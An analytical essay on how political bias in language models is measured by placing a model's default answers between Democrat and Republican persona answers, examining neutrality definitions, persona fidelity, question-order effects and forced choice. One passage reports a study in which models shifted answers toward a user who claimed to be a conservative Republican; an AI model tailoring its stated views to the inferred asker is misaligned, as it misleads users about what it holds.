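The case for the midpoint is strongest when a question of values divides two parties, because the midpoint gives both equal weight and the researcher doesn't have to decide which is right. It is also reasonable to suspect bias when a model is close to one party across dozens of such questions. However, *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that no point on the political spectrum is neutral, because moderate views are a political position too. If a model always recommended a compromise on abortion, its answers would conflict with the views of both people who want a full ban and people who want no restrictions.

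A model can score 0.5 without giving moderate answers, for example by siding with the Democrat in half its runs and with the Republican in the other half. In the 2023 study, a central average often required the model to switch sides between runs, because the four-point scale has no option between "disagree" and "agree". *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* similarly argues that a model can be neutral on average and biased in specific instances. The single answer matters more than the average to someone who asks a question only once.

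The midpoint between the personas is a poor neutral point for factual questions. One Political Compass statement is "Astrology accurately explains many things". The Democrat persona averaged 0.76, the Republican 1.15 and the default 0.70, so the default's score is −0.15, slightly to the left of the Democrat. The model would have to agree more with the statement about astrology to reach the midpoint. A model that strongly disagreed every time would score −1.95, far to the left of the Democrat, just for rejecting astrology.

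Other definitions of neutrality treat facts separately. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) sets different standards for different kinds of prompt, and counts false equivalence between strongly and weakly supported claims as a failure of neutrality. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which compares two online encyclopedias, adapts Wikipedia's rules on neutrality, which require an article to present significant viewpoints fairly and in proportion, distinguish facts from opinions and avoid exaggerating fringe views. These rules don't give a viewpoint half the space just because one of two parties holds it.

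Many political disputes mix facts and values, so a defender of the midpoint can't avoid factual disagreements just by removing the factual questions. Whether a minimum wage should rise, for example, depends partly on how it affects employment and partly on how much weight someone gives to the people who gain and lose. If the parties disagree about the facts as well, the midpoint between their answers is partly a compromise over evidence.

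For questions about what people should do, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* calls instead for a balanced presentation that doesn't steer the reader. A response that presents both cases well and takes no side can't be placed on the line between L and R. Forced choice excludes that response and measures whatever the model picks in its place.

When the parties agree, distance from their midpoint is a poor measure of partisanship. Both American personas rejected the statement that "our race" has many superior qualities, with averages of 0.52 for the Democrat and 0.70 for the Republican. The default rejected it more firmly, at 0.31. Its score is −1.17, more than a full unit to the left of the Democrat, even though all three rejected the statement. If the personas had agreed exactly, R − L would have been zero and the score undefined. Agreement between two parties also doesn't make their position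 neutral, since both can reject a view that many voters hold.

A centrist persona would be no safer as a reference point, because it can share the default's lean. When Debevc and colleagues told the largest Gemma model they tested to answer as a centrist, its answers mostly became milder. The share of "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" answers fell from 61% to 21% on economic statements and from 57% to 26% on social ones. But the share of answers that leaned libertarian-left fell only from 71% to 64% on economic statements and rose from 70% to 71% on social ones.

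A written definition of neutrality may also constrain a model's ratings less than it appears to. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* used language models to rate the articles, with a definition of neutrality in the prompt. When the researchers removed the definition for a sample of articles, 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same and 94% kept the same direction. The models may have already learned Wikipedia's rules, which are widely discussed, but the result also means that the models' default notion of neutrality could have produced nearly the same ratings.

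In a country with five parties, there are several midpoints to choose from. Suppose a model supports a policy in 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 90% of runs when it plays supporters of the five parties, whose vote shares are 10%, 25%, 30%, 20% and 15%. The midpoint between the two largest parties is 25%, and the midpoint between the two most extreme is 50%. The average of the five parties is 42%, or 40.5% when weighted by vote share. A default answer of 41% would be above 25% and 40.5% but below 42% and 50%.

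The parties may also line up differently on different issues. One party might be left-wing on taxes and strict on crime, while another is the reverse. A position score would place both on the single line between two other parties, the anchors, and ignore how far they lie from it. Such combinations can also be hard for models to play. When Debevc and colleagues asked for an authoritarian-left persona, most models moved left on economic statements, but their social answers pointed in the authoritarian direction only about half the time, as expected by chance.

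Equal approval extends more easily to several parties because it needs only an approval score from each group. Stray and colleagues leave open how to measure equality, and the choice can change which response counts as neutral. Suppose 80% of one side and 60% of the other approve of response A, while 58% and 61% approve of response B. B has the smaller difference between sides, but A has the higher approval from its less satisfied side. Stray and colleagues also allow approval to be proportional to each side's size instead of equal. A response could then be neutral even if a small party approved of it much less than a large one did.

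## Do the personas resemble the people they stand for?

The second premise concerns persona fidelity, or how closely the model's Democrat and Republican personas match real Democrats and Republicans. Most researchers who have checked this against surveys found substantial errors. The errors vary in direction, and some distort a position score much more than others.

Early results were encouraging. Motoki and colleagues justified using personas mainly by citing a GPT-3 study by Argyle and colleagues. That study introduced the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how well a model reproduces the links between ideas, attitudes and social backgrounds found in human groups. In one test, GPT-3 took the standpoint of real survey participants and listed four words to describe each party. Human judges thought that people had written 61.2% of GPT-3's lists and 61.7% of the lists that people had actually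 written. However, a list can pass this test by repeating common stereotypes, and a stereotyped persona would be a bad anchor for measuring bias.

In 2023, five political scientists had ChatGPT adopt personas based on 7,530 participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey. Each persona rated social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The averages across all personas were close to the survey's, but combining the parties hid much of the error. Within each party, many averages were off by 10 to 20 points, and the simulated partisans were generally more hostile to the other side than real ones.

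The simulated partisans also differed too little from one another. A researcher who used them to plan a survey on whether partisan hostility had changed since 2012 would have concluded that 33 partisans were enough. Based on the real data, the survey would have needed almost ten times as many.

### How a misplaced anchor changes the score

In a hypothetical question, answers range from 0 (most left-wing) to 100 (most right-wing). Real Democrats average 30, real Republicans average 70, and a model's default answer is 40. With accurate personas, the position score is (40 − 30)/(70 − 30) = 0.25. The table below keeps the default at 40 and changes only the personas.

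| Error in the personas | Democrat | Republican | Position score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 70 | 0.25 |
| Both too extreme | 10 | 90 | 0.375 |
| Both too moderate | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Only the Republican too extreme | 30 | 90 | 0.17 |
| Republican drawn halfway to the default | 30 | 55 | 0.40 |
| Democrat drawn most of the way to the default | 38 | 70 | 0.06 |
| Both drawn halfway to the default | 35 | 55 | 0.25 |

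When a model exaggerates both parties equally, its default looks more central than it is. If the personas are k times as far apart as the real parties but have the same midpoint, the score changes from p to

p′ = 0.5 + (p − 0.5)/k

With personas at 10 and 90, k is 2, so the default's distance from 0.5 is halved. With personas at 40 and 60, k is 0.5, so the distance doubles and the default lands exactly at the Democrat persona's position.

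When only the Republican is a caricature, the default looks more left-wing than it is.

The last three rows of the table show what happens when the model's default leaks into a persona, so that the persona's answer falls somewhere between the real group's answer and the default. Suppose leakage removes a fraction a of the distance between real Democrats and the default, and a fraction b of the distance between the default and real Republicans. Since p/(1 − p) is the ratio of those two distances, the new score satisfies

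p′/(1 − p′) = (1 − a)/(1 − b) × p/(1 − p)

Equal leakage into both personas cancels out, so the score is correct even though both personas are inaccurate. Leakage into only the Republican persona hides part of a left-wing lean, and leakage into only the Democratic persona exaggerates it.

### Parties that are too far apart and too uniform

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compares personas with real respondents in three American surveys. In the first, 622 online workers answered 14 questions on subjects such as climate, taxes and veterans' care. The second comparison used 856 respondents and 12 questions from the 2024 General Social Survey. In the third survey, 1,284 people gave their views on federal spending. The researchers told each model a real respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology,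 then asked it the same questions that person had answered.

Two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B, simulated respondents for all three surveys, and OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1-Sol did so for the survey of online workers. The table shows each figure for the simulated respondents divided by the same figure for the real ones, so a perfect match would be 1. The last column instead compares two separate groups of real people, to show how far the ratios differ from 1 by chance.

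| Ratio of simulated to human figure | Qwen | Gemma | GPT-6.1-Sol | Two human samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan gap | 1.39–1.84 | 1.56–1.76 | 2.23 | 0.98–1.09 |
| Spread within parties | 0.83–0.91 | 0.56–0.63 | 0.41 | 1.00–1.04 |
| Share of variance that party explains | 2.46–3.18 | 3.21–4.30 | 7.56 | 1.01–1.20 |
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.58–2.36 | 2.04–3.23 | 4.65 | 0.98–1.08 |

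The partisan gap is the difference between Democrats' and Republicans' average answers. The spread within parties is the standard deviation of answers among people of the same party. A ratio of 0.41 means that members of a simulated party differed from one another less than half as much as real members do.

The share of variance that party explains depends on both the gap between the parties and the spread within them. Suppose a survey has equally many Democrats and Republicans, a partisan gap of 1 point and a spread within each party of 1.5 points. Each party's average is half a point from the overall average, so differences between the parties contribute 0.5² = 0.25 to the variance, while differences within them contribute 1.5² = 2.25. Party therefore explains 10% of the variance. If the gap were 2.23 times as wide and the spread 0.41 times as large, as they are for GPT-6.1-Sol's personas,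 party would explain 77%.

The correlation between unrelated issues measures how well someone's answer on one subject, such as climate policy, predicts their answer on another, such as veterans' health care. Most real people form their opinions issue by issue, and only those who follow politics closely tend to be consistent across issues. The simulated public was much more consistent, as if nearly everyone in it followed politics closely.

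GPT-6.1-Sol was the least accurate on all four measures, so a newer and more capable model doesn't necessarily produce better personas. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the researchers read the open models' answers one question at a time, while GPT-6.1-Sol answered all of a persona's questions in one response, which may have made its answers more consistent.

The partisan gap matters most of the four ratios for a self-relative baseline, because the anchors are averages. If the exaggeration is symmetrical, a model with a true score of 0.25 would score 0.32 with the narrowest of these gaps and 0.39 with the widest, so the measurement would understate the model's lean. But the ratio only gives the distance between the parties. Both personas could also be too far left, or both too far right, which would change the score differently.

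The usual ways of making personas more varied don't solve the problem. Bang and colleagues tried a higher temperature, longer backstories and instructions such as "Avoid stereotypes", but these changes mostly made the answers more random. When the researchers asked real people the same question twice, ten days apart, the two answers fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint in 8.1% of cases. For Qwen's adjusted personas, the figure was 15% to 18%. The researchers' own remedy gives each persona stable personal views and calibrates the answers to survey results.

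Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found a similar pattern in Europe. They built 14,000 personas from European Social Survey participants, 500 from each of 28 countries, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as those personas. They then measured how much of the variance in answers the personas' characteristics explained, relative to the variance of human answers. The figure was 0.19 for the real people, 0.62 for Gemini and 0.47 for GPT-5-mini. Dividing each model's figure by the human one and taking the square root implies that typical differences between profiles were about 1.8 times as large as in reality for Gemini and 1.6 times for GPT-5-mini, close to the exaggeration of the partisan gap in the American surveys.

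Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination, because the description determines the persona's answers far more than it determines a real person's. The personas matched the typical answer for a profile better than they matched the individual. Their answers correlated with the typical answer at 0.59 (Gemini) and 0.55 (GPT-5-mini), compared with 0.44 for the real respondents' answers. Their correlation with the individual's answers was only 0.28 and 0.26.

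A defender of self-relative baselines could see this as good news, since an anchor is supposed to be typical. The personas do well if all that matters is which profiles agree more than others. But their answers can correlate highly with the human pattern and still exaggerate the differences between profiles. Suchecki and Florès also found that each model shifted all its personas' answers by an amount specific to that model. This would not affect the position score if the default answer shifted equally, but it would if the shift occurred only when the model played a persona.

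### How the description changes the persona

Part of the exaggeration comes from the way researchers turn survey answers into prompts. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) built personas from participants in the 2020 ANES. In each prompt, they told the model that it hated any group the participant had rated at 10 or below on the feeling thermometer, and that it loved any group rated at 90 or above. They also included the participant's party, vote, ideology, background and interests.

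The gap between these personas' ratings of their own party and the other party was 15 points wider than in the real participants' answers. The gap matched the survey's when the researchers removed the statements about love and hate, and fell below it when they also removed the party.

The personas with the accurate gap were implausible in other ways. They still credited their own party with almost every good trait and called members of the other party hypocritical, selfish and mean. The ANES has no comparable questions on traits, but real partisans are unlikely to be so unanimous. The personas' judgements softened only when the prompt no longer named the party.

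Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the cause is salience. A survey asks people to take a position on every topic, including those they rarely think about, but in a prompt each answer becomes an instruction that always applies. Adding a statement that the persona loved or hated soccer did not weaken the effect of the political statements.

If this explanation is right, the personas in the 2023 study should have been especially partisan, because "average republican" gives the model only a party. In other experiments, however, personas based on a bare label were sometimes too mild. For *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues had six models reply to political posts on X in place of 1,186 real users. When the prompt gave only the user's political leaning, most models playing Republicans took the Republican side less consistently than the real users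 had. One of them, DeepSeek, took it in about 45% of its replies, compared with 95% when the prompt gave the user's profile and earlier posts instead.

The extra context also distorted the replies for politically neutral users. With only a label, 71% of DeepSeek's replies for these users were neutral, but with their profiles and posts, only 13% were. Across the models, more context tended to make the replies more extreme and more toxic. Depending on the description, the same model produced mild replies, which are consistent with leakage in a model that avoids taking sides by default, and extreme replies, which look like caricature.

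*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence against a general tendency to exaggerate. The study used base models, which have been trained to continue text but not to act as chat assistants. Simulated partisans rated both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence, and the researchers measured the gap between how favourably a party's own members and its opponents rated it. Among real Americans, the gap was about 1.6 points for each party. When personas were given a short biography that stated their party, it was between 0.2 and 0.6 points in all five models. Long, interview-style life stories widened the gap, but it stayed below the human level in every case.

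Base models follow prompts less reliably, and random answers would pull both parties' personas toward the middle of the scale. That may explain much of the difference from Bang and colleagues' results. Whatever the cause, a position score overstates a model's lean when the personas are too close together.

Kang and colleagues also tested a more elaborate system that used GPT-4o, a chat model. Its gaps of 1.26 and 1.49 points were close to the human ones, but its personas varied too little. The gap for the Democratic Party was therefore 3.6 times the spread among respondents, compared with 2.2 times among real people. A researcher who saw only this ratio would conclude that GPT-4o exaggerated the hostility between the parties, even though the gap in points was slightly too small.

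### Which party do models misrepresent more?

Models tend to be less accurate for Republicans. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations can worsen distributional fit* (2026), this was true of every model tested. On a question about vaccine safety, each step toward the Republican end of a seven-point party scale added 0.05 to the expected error for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.12 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across the full scale, that adds up to 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1. These are absolute errors, so they don't show whether the simulated Republicans were too conservative or too moderate.

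Kang and colleagues also report worse results for Republicans in most settings, but the pattern depends on the question. The Republican answers fitted the survey less well in 21 of 26 combinations of model and prompt (counted from the published results) for ratings of the parties' traits, but in only 12 for questions about which party would undermine democracy.

The direction of the error is less consistent. Nudo and colleagues found that models caricature right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones, but in the early thermometer test of ChatGPT, the simulated Democrats gave especially extreme answers. The Republican persona in the 2023 study was flat compared with the Democrat, and the soldier persona that answered like a Democrat could be leakage.

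Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues (2026), in *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure*, show that models can err in different directions on the same task. They had five models choose friends for 100 personas from an ANES survey, then compared the political mix of those friends with what the real respondents reported about their friends and family. Two Llama models and the larger of two Qwen models separated the parties too strongly. Llama-3.1 70B was off by more than a point on a five-point scale, with too many friends from the persona's own party and too few from the other. Mistral 7B and the smaller Qwen model erred mainly by choosing too few Republicans, even as friends for Republican personas.

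These errors changed little with the temperature or the order of the details in the prompt. Choosing friends differs from answering policy questions, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the errors would be in a political questionnaire. But if models err in different directions, a single correction can't fix the anchors of all of them, and a ranking of models by position score would partly reflect which kind of error each one makes.

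### People exaggerate too

Some of the exaggeration resembles the way people stereotype groups. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, explain it with the idea from psychology that a trait seems representative of a group if it is much more common there than elsewhere, even if most members lack it. Only about 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, but fewer than 2% worldwide do, so red hair comes to mind when people think of the Irish. Someone who relies on such traits to describe a party will exaggerate what sets it apart from its rival.

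The researchers use a formula in which a stereotype starts from a real difference and stretches it:

believed average = (1 + γ) × own group's real average − γ × other group's real average

When γ = 0, the belief is accurate. In the example with real averages of 30 and 70, a γ of 0.5 puts Republicans at 1.5 × 70 − 0.5 × 30 = 90 and Democrats at 10, the anchors in the "both too extreme" row of the table. If both parties have the same γ, the believed gap is 1 + 2γ times the real one, so the partisan gaps that Bang and colleagues found correspond to a γ of about 0.2 to 0.6.

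Jeoung and colleagues asked six models to guess where the Democratic and Republican parties stood on ten ANES questions. People had already made the same guesses, and Democrats and Republicans had stated their own positions. Both people and models exaggerated, but the models did so more. The comparison with people's guesses is the most informative, because a party's official position can differ from its supporters' average view. A model that places the Democratic Party to the left of its voters may be right about the party, but this wouldn't explain why the models' guesses were more extreme than people's guesses about the same parties. Warning the models about this kind of stereotyping in the prompt reduced the exaggeration but did not remove it.

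Models may also learn people's mistakes about the other party from their training text. Much of what Americans write about Republicans or Democrats comes from people outside that party. Kang and colleagues therefore distinguish between a persona that answers as a member of the group would and one that answers as outsiders imagine a member would. Surveys show that these answers can differ widely, since each party greatly overestimates the other's willingness to undermine democracy. A persona based on outsiders' descriptions could be wrong and still convince many readers.

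### Why the default and the personas may share an error

The training that makes chat models polite and inoffensive is a likely source of errors in both the default and the personas. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, had three such models answer ten ANES questions as 5,441 simulated respondents. On sensitive topics, the answers leaned further toward the socially approved option than the survey results did, for example toward more government spending to help people pay for health insurance. The researchers could identify a socially approved option for nine of the questions, and it was always the more left-wing one.

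Suppose that before this training, the invented model's default was 50 and its personas were accurate, at 30 and 70, giving a score of 0.5. Training moves the default to 40 and the Republican persona to 55, but leaves the Democratic persona at 30 because its answers were already acceptable. The score falls to 0.25 when measured against real partisans, but only to 0.40 when measured against the model's own personas, so the shared error hides more than half of the change.

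Whether real models behave this way is uncertain. Chapala and colleagues compared whole samples instead of each party separately, so their results don't show that the Republican personas moved more than the Democratic ones. The researchers suggest that training caused the drift, but they didn't test versions of the models from before that training. Asking what "this respondent" would think, instead of addressing the model as the respondent, reliably reduced the drift in two of the three models. This finding favours the 2023 design, because Motoki and colleagues also asked for predictions about other people.

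### How wrong would the 2023 personas have to be?

The answers published with the 2023 study can be used to calculate how large the persona errors would have to be to overturn its conclusion. Over the 62 statements, the default was a net 5.3 points from the Democrat persona and 40.2 points from the Republican one. The conclusion would be wrong if the default was really halfway between actual Democrats and actual Republicans. In that case, if the Republican persona was accurate, real Democrats would have been 40.2 points from the default, and the Democrat persona must have drifted 87% of the way from them to the default. If instead the Democrat persona was accurate, the Republican persona must have been 7.6 times as far from the default as real Republicans were.

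Smaller errors in both personas could have the same effect, but they would still need to be large. Even if the Republican persona were twice as far from the default as real Republicans are, the Democrat persona would need to have drifted 74% of the way. For comparison, the widest partisan gap Bang and colleagues found was 2.23 times the human one. Inaccurate personas alone are therefore unlikely to explain why the default was closer to the Democrat persona.

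The size of the lean is much less certain. If the default had leaked halfway into one persona, the measured score of 0.12 would correspond to a true score of 0.06 or 0.21, depending on which persona it was. Leakage could have been unusually strong in this study because the model gave its default answer and both personas' answers in response to a single prompt.

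## How the order and context of questions move the result

The 2023 study took its default answers and both sets of persona answers from the same prompts. Any of these answers could therefore have influenced the others, although the third premise is that none did.

One such influence is anchoring, in which one answer in a prompt pulls a later one toward it or pushes it away. (The anchors of a scale are different: they are the persona answers that mark its ends.) *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a 1997 Gallup poll in which anchoring also affected people's answers. Half of the respondents were asked about Bill Clinton and then Al Gore, and the other half about Gore and then Clinton. Of those asked about Clinton first, 50% called him honest and trustworthy, and of those asked about Gore first, 68% said the same of Gore. When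 each man came second, the figures were 57% for Clinton and 60% for Gore, so the gap shrank from 18 points to 3.

### What happened when Fraser swapped the parties

AI Snake Oil quotes a prompt that required one line per statement, with the model's own choice always first, then the Democrat's, then the Republican's. Motoki and colleagues used this wording for the main test, the neutral questions and the IDRlabs questionnaire. Their article describes the default as the answer ChatGPT gives when nobody has specified a political side, which doesn't fit a prompt that names both parties. They report no run with the order of the parties swapped.

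Colin Fraser tried swapping the order of the two parties in ChatGPT. When the prompt named the Democrat first, ChatGPT's own choice agreed with the Democrat's more often than with the Republican's, as in the study. The result reversed when the prompt named the Republican first. In a post that Birchtree quotes, Fraser says ChatGPT agreed with the first-named party 81% of the time.

If he tested both orders equally often and each choice agreed with exactly one party, swapping the order changed the rate of agreement with the Democrat by 62 percentage points. We can't tell from the 81% whether ChatGPT also favored one party overall. It might have agreed with the Democrat 81% of the time when the Democrat came first and 19% when the Democrat came second, an average of 50%. The figures could also have been 95% and 33%, an average of 64%.

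AI Snake Oil, co-written by Arvind Narayanan, concluded that the study's finding is "an artifact of the order". Pixel Envy's *Claims About ChatGPT’s Supposed Liberal Bias Are Wildly Overstated* reproduces a list by Narayanan in which the order effect is one of four flaws, each fatal on its own. These conclusions go further than Fraser's result. The study used text-davinci-003, while Fraser's posts name ChatGPT without a version, at a time when it offered both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He showed that changing the order of two words can reverse the verdict in a related product, so results from one order alone are weak evidence of bias. His test does not establish that text-davinci-003 would also have reversed, or that ChatGPT has no political lean.

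The order effect may have been weaker in this study, judging by its neutral questions. These used the same prompt, with the Democrat first, yet both personas' answers correlated strongly with the default. So the model did not side with the first-named party on every subject, although the neutral questions included truisms about comfortable beds, which gave the personas little room to differ.

The model also did not simply reuse its own answer for the Democrat. On the statement that what consenting adults do in a private bedroom is no business of the state, the default answer was "agree" in 98 of 100 runs, but the Democrat's answer was something other than "agree" in at least half of them (both figures follow from the published averages and standard deviations). Earlier answers could still have had a weaker influence on later ones.

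### Each answer depends on the ones before it

A language model bases each new word on all the text so far, including its own. If a₁ is the model's own choice, a₂ the Democrat's and a₃ the Republican's, the probability of a line of answers is

P(a₁, a₂, a₃) = P(a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁) × P(a₃ | a₁, a₂)

The vertical bar means "given", and every term also depends on the prompt and the lines already written. The Democrat's answer is independent of the model's own choice only if P(a₂ | a₁) is the same for every a₁. *SCBO* (2026), which proposes a way to group survey questions into shared prompts, treats dependence between answers as an advantage, because a real person's answers are also related.

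In the 2023 prompt, the model gave its default answer to each statement first and the Democrat's answer next. The party names and the personas' answers to earlier statements could therefore affect the default, but the personas' answers to the same statement could not. An order effect like Fraser's could have two causes, and Fraser's percentages fit either. The model might shift its default toward the first-named party, or it might shift the first persona's answer toward its default. In the study, a shift toward the default would affect the Democrat's answers, and if it affected only those, it would exaggerate a left-wing lean.

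Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured how strongly one answer affects the next in 22 open models. Armstrong wrote the model's reply to a question such as "Is chess a sport?" as either "yes" or "no", then asked a related question. The two conversations differed only in that word, so it must have caused any difference in the second answer. In 21 of the models, it changed the probability of a second "yes" or "no" answer being "yes" by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the change was 71 points, nearly always toward the earlier answer.

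The direction of the effect varied between models. An earlier "yes" made a later "yes" more likely for 93% of question pairs in one Mistral model, but only 19% in a Llama model of similar size. In one Qwen3 model, the share was 12% when the prompt asked for answers as a survey respondent and 81% when it asked for answers as a helpful assistant. An earlier "yes" can reasonably make a later "yes" less likely, since someone who calls chess a sport may deny that it is mainly a hobby. But if changing the persona can reverse the effect, the same earlier answer could move a model's default and persona answers in opposite directions. Armstrong's questions were not about party politics, so the effect may differ in size in a political questionnaire.

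According to AI Snake Oil, Fraser also found strong evidence that ChatGPT "simply forgets what it's supposed to do" partway through a long list and answers all the remaining questions in the same way. Shuffling the statements spreads the resulting errors evenly across them but doesn't remove them. If the model gives all three roles the same answer on every late line, the three averages move closer together and the position score stays the same. If it repeats "agree, agree, disagree", its default matches the Democrat on those lines, whatever the content of the statements. If a quarter of the lines were like this, the gap between the default's and the Democrat's averages would shrink by a quarter.

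Sensitivity to the order of questions also depends on the model. In *CAPE* (2025), reordering a personality questionnaire changed the profiles of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B considerably, while those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo stayed stable. Fraser swapped the personas, not the questions, so the two results don't conflict.

The obvious remedy is to ask each question in a new session. Brookings' *The politics of AI* describes tests from April 2023 that did this with ChatGPT. ChatGPT received each assertion in two opposite forms, and the order of the two made no difference.

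However, separate sessions don't always produce more realistic personas. In *QSTN*, Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) had ten models answer 16 feeling-thermometer questions as 7,530 ANES participants, which gave 10.8 million answers. When a large Llama model answered all the questions in one response, the spread of its answers within each social group was about 8% closer to the real one than when it answered each question in its own session. The smallest Gemma model did better with separate sessions. The Llama model may have done better with a single response because real participants also answer a survey in one sitting and remember what they have said.

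This defends the 2023 prompt less than it seems to, because a single persona answered every question in these lists, whereas the 2023 prompt had the model switch between three roles on every line. Some consistency within a persona is realistic, but there is no reason for a Republican's answer to depend on what a Democrat has just said.

### Options and party names as cues

The 2023 prompt always listed the options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Kreutner and colleagues report that all nine models in their earlier research favoured whichever option came last. Llama-3.1-8B chose the same option more than 20 times as often when it was last as when it was first. This preference would mostly cancel out of the position score if it were equally strong in all three roles, but not if it affected the default more than the personas. That might happen if a persona gives the model a clearer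 reason to choose one side.

Repeating a question doesn't reveal such preferences. Kang tested a small Qwen model on 18 pairs of yes-or-no questions, and its answers to 17 of them were almost completely predictable. Yet several of the conclusions about order effects changed when Kang swapped the labels for "yes" and "no".

The shifts in the 2023 default answers between countries suggest that party names can act as cues too. The default answer on whether controlling inflation is more important than controlling unemployment averaged 1.72 out of 3 in the Brazilian run and 1.09 in the British one. The names may have led the model to answer for one country's economy. That would be sensible in a conversation, but it would mean the default was no longer an answer without context.

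A party label can also change a model's answers when it describes the person asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70–77% of questions by default, but on only 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican.

### Personas that use the scale differently

Placing the default between two personas assumes that a 7 out of 10 means the same in all three roles. Results from the 0-to-10 version of the 2023 test cast doubt on this. The Democrat persona averaged higher than the default on 53 of the 62 statements, and about one point higher over the whole questionnaire (calculated from the published averages). It agreed more than the default with both the left-wing principle "from each according to his ability" (8.50 compared with 7.51) and the conservative statement that mothers' first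 duty is to be homemakers (4.64 compared with 2.57).

If the default were further left than the Democrat, it would agree less with the statement about mothers but more with the left-wing principle. A more likely explanation is that the model tended to give higher numbers when it answered for a Democrat. This makes the default look too left-wing on conservative statements and too right-wing on progressive ones. The two errors can cancel out only if the questionnaire balances the two kinds of statement. Presenting every assertion in two opposite forms, as Brookings did, provides that balance.

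Personas can also make a model more cautious. In pilot runs for *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which compared simulated and real respondents to a Lithuanian survey, several models tended to choose the middle of a five-point scale when they played personas, but not when they had no profile to play. The researchers added an instruction to use the full range. Without such an instruction, the two ends of a position score would be too close together, and the model's default position would look more extreme than it is.

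Models' internal representations also suggest that a persona does more than shift the default by a fixed amount. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and researchers can use opposites such as "good" and "bad" to define an axis and see where other words fall on it. *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) did this for 9,493 common words in Llama 3.1 8B. Without a persona, a word's position between "liberal" and "conservative" had almost no correlation with its position between "good" and "bad" (0.02). Words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" when the model responded as a liberal Democrat (0.75), as were words closer to "conservative" when it responded as a conservative Republican (0.79). Seven other models changed in similar ways.

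The change also affected how the model represented whole statements. Kozlowski and colleagues trained classifiers on the model's internal activity, when it had no persona, to tell true statements from false ones. The classifiers rated typical liberal claims on controversial subjects as mostly true when the model had no persona, but as mostly false when it played a conservative.

A good impersonation may need this kind of change, because liberals and conservatives associate different things with the same words. It could be a problem for a self-relative baseline if personas also use "agree" and "strongly agree" differently. Kozlowski and colleagues did not test how personas use a questionnaire's response options, so their evidence for such a shift is only indirect.

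### A design that would detect these effects

A researcher could start by giving each role its own sessions, with no mention of either party in the default ones. Changing one feature at a time would then show how much each affects the result.

| Change | What different answers would reveal |
|---|---|
| Put all three roles in one prompt, with the Democrat first in half the runs and the Republican first in the others | Effects of sharing a prompt and of party order |
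| In that shared prompt, ask for the model's own choice last | A pull from the persona answers on the default |
| Ask one statement per session instead of the whole list | Carry-over between statements |
| Reverse the order of the options | A preference for a place on the list |
| Replace each statement with its opposite | A tendency to agree with anything |
| Add irrelevant personas, such as an average left-handed person | An effect of playing any persona at all |

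The irrelevant personas help separate the effect of a party label from the effect of role-play. Suppose that on a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right), the default answer is 40, the Democrat's is 30 and the Republican's is 70, so the default's position score is 0.25. If left-handed and right-handed personas both average 46, role-play alone seems to move the answer six points to the right. Measured from 46, the score would be 0.40. Both scores are worth reporting, because 46 is a fairer baseline for comparing personas and 40 is the answer a user would get without assigning one. Several irrelevant personas would be better than one, since any single persona might have political associations.

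With 62 statements, three roles and 100 runs, asking each statement in its own session would take 18,600 sessions, compared with 100 for the original test. Keeping each role's list together would take only 300, but would leave some carry-over between statements. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that many of a model's ratings changed when it gave them together instead of separately, and recommends separate questions whenever independence matters.

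Separate sessions prevent one role's answers from anchoring another's, and the order of the parties doesn't matter because no prompt names both. Averaging over both orders of the answer options offsets a preference for the last one. But *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), a simulation of a housing survey, points out that if two question orders give different estimates, the pooled number is not a stable property of the model alone. If ChatGPT agreed with the Democrat 95% of the time in one order and 33% in the other, the average of 64% would not describe its behaviour in either. A researcher should therefore report both figures.

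None of these changes would make an inaccurate persona accurate.

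## Is the default answer a fixed property of the model?

The 2023 study got a default answer to every Political Compass statement because its prompt required one. That year, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of AI Snake Oil put the same 62 statements to ChatGPT without requiring a choice. GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 52 and answered 5 directly, while GPT-3.5 declined on 33 and answered 24 directly. When the prompt required a multiple-choice answer, both models answered directly about 80% of the time. A single instruction changed GPT-4's usual response from declining to giving an opinion, which conflicts with the fourth premise, that the default answer is a stable property of the model.

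### What forced choice replaces

In early 2024, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues tested ten models on the same statements (*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*). They first listed the four options without telling the models to pick one. Five of the models, including all four GPT models, chose an option for at most one statement. Even the most compliant model, from Mistral, failed to choose about a quarter of the time.

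In a sample of 100 responses without a valid choice, 63 gave arguments for both sides, 22 argued for one side and only 6 refused to answer. Forced choice therefore mostly made the model pick one answer where it would otherwise have discussed both sides.

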